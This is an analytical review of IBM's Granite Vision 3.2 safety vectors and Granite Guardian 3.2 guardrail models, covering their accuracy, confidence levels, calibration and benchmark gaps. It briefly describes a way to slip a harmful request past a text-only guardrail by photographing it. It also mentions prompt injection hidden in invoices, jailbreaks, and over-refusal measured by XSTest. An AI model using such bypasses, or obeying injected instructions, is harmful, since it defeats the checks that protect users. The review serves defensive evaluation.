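Without safety vectors, the model was simply asked whether the image and instruction were harmful, and it was right for 86.0% of the VLGuard inputs. With safety vectors, its accuracy rose to 96.2%. On a separate test of spotting false claims about images, accuracy rose less, from 78.0% to 80.7%.

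Arbelle and colleagues used only the "unsafe" category of VLGuard, so every input in the test was harmful, and a program that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%. Safety vectors cut the share of missed inputs from 14% to about 4%, but the test didn't measure how many ordinary invoices they would block. A company would need to know that before using them.

The labelled examples also came from VLGuard's own training set, so the method may do worse on other kinds of harm. Arbelle and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples may not cover every safety problem, and they plan to try more.

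Safety vectors leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they don't make its answers safer, however accurately they classify requests. A model can label a request harmful when asked about it and still carry it out when given the request directly. The vectors help only if a developer's software checks the classification first and blocks harmful requests. IBM didn't report testing the vectors on RTVLM's jailbreaks, where the preview did worst.

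### Does the download include the classifier?

The released model does not seem to include the safety module. The file list for IBM's *granite-vision-3.2-2b* on Hugging Face shows the model's parameters, its configuration and the files that process text and images, but no separate classifier and no file of stored averages or chosen heads. *IBM Granite now has eyes*, an IBM Research post about the first version of Granite Vision, describes the safety module as a plan for future releases.

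At least one outside analysis, NAND Research's *Research Note*, wrongly describes the classifier as part of Granite Vision 3.2 and credits it with reducing the need for later safety checks. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract of an IBM demonstration, also called *Granite Vision*, introduces the safety method and then links to the 3.2 download.

Since the weights are open, a developer could rebuild the classifier from the paper. They would need to collect labelled examples, choose how many attention heads to keep and write software to read those heads' outputs.

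### What the Vision cards warn about

The Granite Vision 3.2 card has its own limitations section, unlike the Granite 3.2 Instruct card, which refers readers to the previous model. IBM repeats its general warning about inaccurate, biased or unsafe responses and adds three more specific points.

The first is hallucination, where a model makes up information. IBM writes that small models may be more prone to it, but this "remains uncertain". The warning in the preview card described hallucination as copying text word for word from the training data. That is memorization, a different problem, and IBM was right to change the description.

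The new wording is still vague for a model that companies will use to read invoices. The card gives no hallucination rate or advice about checking figures, and it doesn't mention the unfiltered answers in the training data. The paper gives a more useful warning by reporting that when the preview reproduced tables from financial documents, its output scored only 0.54 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. The score covers layout as well as content, so it isn't an error rate for the numbers, and Pixtral scored slightly lower. Still, such tables need checking before they go into a company's accounts.

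IBM also recommends using the model for documents, because more general image tasks may carry a higher risk of biased or harmful output. This advice is reasonable, but it is in tension with the same card's intended-use section, which promotes general image understanding for "a broader range of business applications".

Letters and invoices from strangers could also contain hidden instructions to the model that reads them, a form of prompt injection. The model card doesn't mention this risk.

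The third point is a recommendation to use Granite Guardian alongside the model, which the preview card didn't have.

In the 3.3 card, IBM added the safety scores and said it had trained the model further on public and synthetic safety data. IBM doesn't identify the datasets, but if they included VLGuard's training set, some of the improvement on VLGuard could come from familiarity with that kind of question. IBM also softened the warnings, changing "unsafe" responses to "offensive or unwanted" ones and "biased or harmful output" to the vaguer "unwanted output".

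### Could Guardian 3.2 check the images?

Granite Guardian almost certainly can't process images, although IBM doesn't state this on the Vision card. IBM describes Guardian there as an instruct model, and NVIDIA lists the first Guardian models as guardrails based on language models. When IBM announced Granite 3.1, including Guardian 3.1, it said that multimodal features would come in early 2025. Plowden writes that one of the new 3.2 versions of Guardian derives from a small language model. None of these descriptions mentions an image encoder.

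Guardian can therefore check the typed question and the written answer, but not the image. Suppose someone photographs a handwritten request for bomb-making instructions and types "Please answer the question in this image." Guardian would probably not flag the typed prompt, which is harmless, but it could still flag the answer if it contained the instructions. Guardian also can't check whether an invoice total in an answer matches the one on the page, because it only receives the text.

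For documents, a developer could extract the text with separate software, such as IBM's Docling, and give that to Guardian as well. This would deal with the handwritten note if the software could read it. It would not help with a photograph that contains no text, or with a harmless caption that becomes hateful under a particular picture.

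## Granite Guardian 3.2: smaller guardrail models that state their confidence

IBM recommends running Granite Guardian alongside its other models. How much this helps depends on how often Guardian is right and whether developers can tell when it is likely to be wrong. To help with the latter, IBM made version 3.2 output a confidence level, High or Low, after each verdict.

### How Guardian reaches a verdict

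Guardian is a language model that IBM trained to decide whether text matches the description of a risk. Its prompt follows a fixed template: a statement that the model is a safety agent, the message to check, a definition of the risk, and an instruction to answer Yes or No. Yes always means the risk is present.

*Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, IBM's model card for the larger of the two new models, includes an example about an invented people called Karethians. A user writes that society was better when Karethians stayed at home. The developer has chosen "social bias" as the risk, so the template defines it as prejudice against groups with a shared identity. Guardian should answer Yes.

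If the developer doesn't choose a risk, Guardian checks for general harm. Each prompt contains only one risk definition, so checking an answer for both violence and factual errors means running Guardian twice.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM trained the first version. Three people independently labelled each of 7,000 prompt-response pairs as safe or unsafe. IBM then ran an early Guardian on new examples and had people label 1,000 for which the model gave Yes and No about equal probability. IBM also added artificial examples, including jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to smash a ball in tennis.

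### The risks it covers

Guardian 3.2 checks for three groups of risks:

- **Harm.** This general category includes social bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, harm engagement and evasiveness.
- **Errors in retrieval-based answers.** Some applications search for documents and have a model answer from them, which developers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Guardian can check whether the documents are relevant, whether they support the answer (groundedness), and whether the answer addresses the question.
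- **Faulty function calls.** Guardian can check whether an AI agent's call to other software has the wrong form or contains made-up values.

Harm engagement and evasiveness are new checks that do not appear in the card for the previous version, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*. Harm engagement means going along with a harmful request or endorsing it. Evasiveness means avoiding a request without a good reason. It is odd to list evasiveness under harm, but the two checks work well together, because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the harm engagement check but fail the evasiveness check. IBM also added a way to check the last turn of a longer conversation.

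Developers who get Guardian through Ollama might not learn about any of this. *Granite guardian models*, IBM's Ollama page for the 3.2 versions, leaves out both new risks and describes the output as a single token, Yes or No.

### Two smaller models, but no new 8B

IBM made the 5B model by removing layers from Guardian 3.1 8B. A layer is one of the processing steps that text goes through in a language model. An earlier version of the card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 5B* (2025), describes the method:

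1. The researchers measured how much each of the 40 layers changed the numbers passing through it, using cosine similarity.
2. They considered only layers between the 10th and the 30th, because the early layers extract features from the text and the last ones make the decision.
3. They removed the ten layers that changed the numbers least, then retrained the model on 80% of the original data to repair the damage.
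4. They removed two more layers and retrained the model again.

This removed 12 of the 40 layers, or 30%. Cutting all 12 at once gave worse results in earlier experiments, but the two-step version also got more training, which may explain some of the difference.

IBM deleted this explanation when it renamed the model 3.2. The new card still refers to details "in its own section below", but that section isn't there. The sample code is also missing a slash in the model's name, so it won't run as printed.

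The other new model, 3B-A800M, is a mixture of experts that uses about 800 million of its three billion parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to run. Its card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.2 3B-A800M* (2025), recommends it for applications with strict cost or speed requirements.

SiliconANGLE's *IBM debuts new Granite 3.2 family of models that include reasoning* (2025) also mentions a third model, reporting that IBM released the two new sizes "alongside the updated 8B version". Techzine's *IBM introduces new Granite models with optional reasoning capabilities* repeats this but credits SiliconANGLE, so it isn't independent confirmation.

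The reports were almost certainly wrong. IBM mentions only "slimmed-down size options" in its press release, and its Ollama page offers only the 3B and 5B models. NAND Research describes these as alternatives to "the previous 8B model". An 8B Guardian with 3.2 in its name does exist, but it only detects factual errors, and Featherless' *granite-guardian-3.2-8b-factuality-detection* (2025) dates it to November 2025.

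### What the confidence level adds

Guardian 3.1 could already indicate how sure it was, but a developer had to calculate this from the probabilities of the possible first tokens. Padhi and colleagues' method takes the 20 most likely tokens and adds up the probabilities of all the versions of "Yes", such as "yes" in lower case. It does the same for "No". Then:

probability of risk = Yes / (Yes + No)

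If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.33, the probability of risk is 0.66 / 0.99, or about 0.67. The developer can then choose a threshold. A children's website might block anything above 0.3, while a company that studies online abuse might block only scores above 0.9.

Guardian 3.2 instead writes its confidence as text after the verdict, which IBM calls verbalized confidence. This is easier to use and works even if the software running the model doesn't show token probabilities. But there are only two confidence levels, so developers can't use them to set a fine threshold. IBM points those who need one to a separate guide on token probabilities.

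The 3.1 and 3.2 model cards use the same example. A user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink. The assistant suggests ten things, including rotten eggs and a used diaper, then adds that such pranks aren't a good idea. Guardian 3.1 8B outputs "Yes" with a 0.995 probability of risk, while Guardian 3.2 5B outputs "Yes" with "High" confidence.

In a second example, an assistant gives the wrong date for a film's first showing, and the 3.2 model again outputs Yes, High. The date is wrong, whereas people could reasonably disagree about the prank. Padhi and colleagues acknowledge that harm often depends on context that Guardian doesn't have. An example of Low would have been more helpful, but neither 3.2 card includes one.

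A developer might use the levels like this:

| Guardian's output | Possible action |
|---|---|
| Yes, High | Block the message |
| Yes, Low | Ask a person to review it |
| No, Low | Run a second check |
| No, High | Allow the message |

"High" describes confidence in the verdict rather than the amount of danger, so "No, High" is the most reassuring result. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* blurs this distinction by describing Guardian's numerical score as a measure of severity. It recommends treating scores up to 0.3 as safe, reviewing those from 0.4 to 0.7, and flagging or restricting those from 0.8. These thresholds are reasonable starting points, but if the score is the probability that Padhi and colleagues calculate, a mild swear word could score 0.99 and a carefully disguised threat 0.5.

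### Can developers trust the levels?

A confidence level is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, which is called calibration. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be correct.

Guardian's confidence label has only two levels, High and Low, so a developer needs to know how often the verdicts at each level are correct. If Guardian were correct in 97% of its High verdicts and 70% of its Low ones, it would make sense to have a person review the Low ones. If it were correct 85% of the time at both levels, the labels would be useless for deciding which verdicts to review.

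The 3.2 Guardian cards don't give these percentages, report any calibration test, or explain how IBM trained the models to choose between High and Low. The paper by Padhi and colleagues came out before the feature existed, so it doesn't cover these points either.

IBM showed it could do this with an add-on it made for Granite 3.2 8B Instruct. The add-on states how certain the model is of its answers, in ten steps from 5% to 95%. In the add-on's model card, IBM defines calibration and reports an experiment to check it on unfamiliar kinds of data.

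The routing table above is only a guess until someone publishes a similar test for Guardian or a company runs its own. To do that, the company could label several hundred of its own messages, run Guardian on them, and compare the accuracy of the High and Low verdicts.

### Did the smaller models keep their performance?

IBM reports two kinds of score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that the model flags:

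F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Guardian 3.0 8B, for example, had a recall of 0.735 and a precision of 0.781, so it missed roughly a quarter of the harmful examples, and about a fifth of its warnings were wrong. Its F1 was about 0.76.

AUC measures how well a model ranks examples by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

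The table compares the new models with the old ones. The scores for Guardian 3.1 2B come from *granite guardian 3.1 2b*, a page by the model-hosting company Featherless.

| Test | 3.1 8B | 3.2 5B | 3.1 2B | 3.2 3B-A800M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (F1) | 0.80 | 0.784 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Retrieval-based answers (average AUC) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Function calls (average AUC) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.65 to 0.82 on individual tests | 0.70 |

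In its press release, IBM claims that the smaller models "maintain performance" at a 30% reduction in size. Plowden writes of "minimal loss in performance", which is more accurate for the 5B model because its averages fell only slightly.

Some individual function-call scores changed more than the average, though. The AUC on the ToolACE dataset fell from 0.88 to 0.78, while the score for Java rose from 0.79 to 0.86. The 3.2 card gives an average of 0.79, although its eight scores average 0.78. The 3.1 card gives no average, so the 0.80 in the table is a simple average of its eight scores.

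Pruning doesn't seem to have caused most of the drop in the harm score. The January version of the 5B model, with the 12 layers already removed, scored 0.795. The February version, to which IBM had added the new risks and the confidence level, scored 0.784.

The 3B-A800M model scored lower than the older 2B model on harm detection and much lower on retrieval-based answers. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, its F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.73 for both larger models. A company might accept the lower performance for the extra speed.

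Both 3.2 cards also claim that the model "outperforms other open-source models in the same space on standard benchmarks", without giving any competitor's scores. Padhi and colleagues do give some. On harm, Meta's best Llama Guard model had an F1 of 0.723, lower than either new Guardian's. But on the retrieval tests, WeCheck, a specialist model with only 0.4 billion parameters, averaged 0.850, higher than both new Guardians.

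### What the scores leave out

The worst score on the 5B card is an F1 of 0.43 on part of XSTest, a benchmark for finding models that refuse too much. The score is low mostly because of the labels, which count every response that complies with a request as harmful and every refusal as safe, even if the request was innocent.

This part has 271 compliant responses, and another part, limited to harmful requests, has 103. If the smaller part is a subset of the larger one, a perfect guardrail that flagged only those 103 would score 0.55 on the larger part. The smaller part is a fairer test, and the 5B model scored 0.82 on it.

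The 5B model has high AUCs on the two new risks, from 0.91 to 0.97. These scores measure how well Guardian agrees with Mixtral, because that language model, rather than people, supplied the labels treated as correct. If Mixtral often mislabels sensible refusals as evasive, a Guardian model that makes the same mistake gets a high score.

Some checks have no published score. The harm tests all use the general definition of harm, so they don't measure how well Guardian detects social bias or profanity when a developer selects those risks. The retrieval tests cover whether a source supports a piece of text, but not whether the documents or the answer are relevant.

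The tests also contain far more harmful material than most businesses would see. About 40% of the examples in Padhi and colleagues' harm benchmarks count as harmful. They found that Guardian 3.0 8B caught 68% of the harmful examples when it wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones.

If 100 of a company's 10,000 messages were harmful, Guardian would, at those rates, catch 68 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so about 94% of its warnings would be false alarms. Ordinary messages are probably easier to judge than benchmark examples, so the real figure might be lower. A reliable confidence level would help most when most warnings are false alarms, but neither F1 nor AUC measures whether Guardian's confidence levels are reliable.

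### Limits on use

IBM sets out four main limits on the 5B card:

- Developers must use Guardian only with the prescribed template, to get Yes or No verdicts.
- IBM trained and tested it only in English.
- Developers need to test any risk definitions they write themselves.
- Adversarial attacks may cause "unexpected, potentially unsafe, or harmful outputs".

The last point means an attack could make the guardrail itself produce something harmful. An application should accept only the expected outputs from Guardian and never show its raw text to users. The sample code marks any verdict other than Yes or No as "Failed", but the developer has to decide what happens next, and blocking the message is the safer choice.

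The English-only limit leaves no evidence that Guardian works in the other eleven languages that Granite 3.2 Instruct supports.

These warnings are almost identical to those on the 3.1 card. IBM added the two new risks to the list of uses but added no advice about confidence levels. The 3.2 card also leaves out a table describing the 18 people who labelled the training data, all of whom lived in the United States. The table was useful because ideas about what is offensive vary between countries.

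### How Guardian ranks elsewhere

The Guardian family has done well in outside rankings. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the family led GuardBench, a benchmark for guardrail models, and attributes much of its ability to the quality of its training data. IBM also reports in its current Guardian documentation that, as of October 2025, the family had stayed in the top three on LLM-AggreFact, a ranking of models that check claims against documents.

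These results are encouraging because IBM didn't design the rankings. But the rankings cover a family of models, and a high position for one version is weak evidence of how a smaller one performs. The 5B and 3B-A800M models' scores on IBM's own tests differ enough that developers should look for results for the exact model they plan to use.

### What replaced the confidence level

IBM soon dropped the confidence level from the main Guardian models. Guardian 3.3 gives a "score" that is just yes or no. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before giving the score, and a faster mode that gives only the score.

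IBM's documentation for 3.3 uses the same example of the film with the wrong date. The model quotes the relevant sentences from the source, explains the contradiction and identifies the incorrect date, instead of answering "High". This explanation is more useful than one word because a reviewer can check it against the document. However, it takes longer to produce and, like any chain of thought, can be misleading.

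Written reasoning also doesn't replace a confidence level. A company with thousands of flagged messages needs a quick way to decide which to review first, and a yes or no with an explanation doesn't provide that. Developers could go back to calculating the probability from the tokens, as they did with 3.1.

IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* keeps the two modes and reports large improvements with custom criteria. Some more specialized tools still indicate uncertainty. The factual-error detector from November 2025 gives a confidence level, and the policy-compliance checker in IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* can return "Ambiguous" when its confidence is too low for a verdict.
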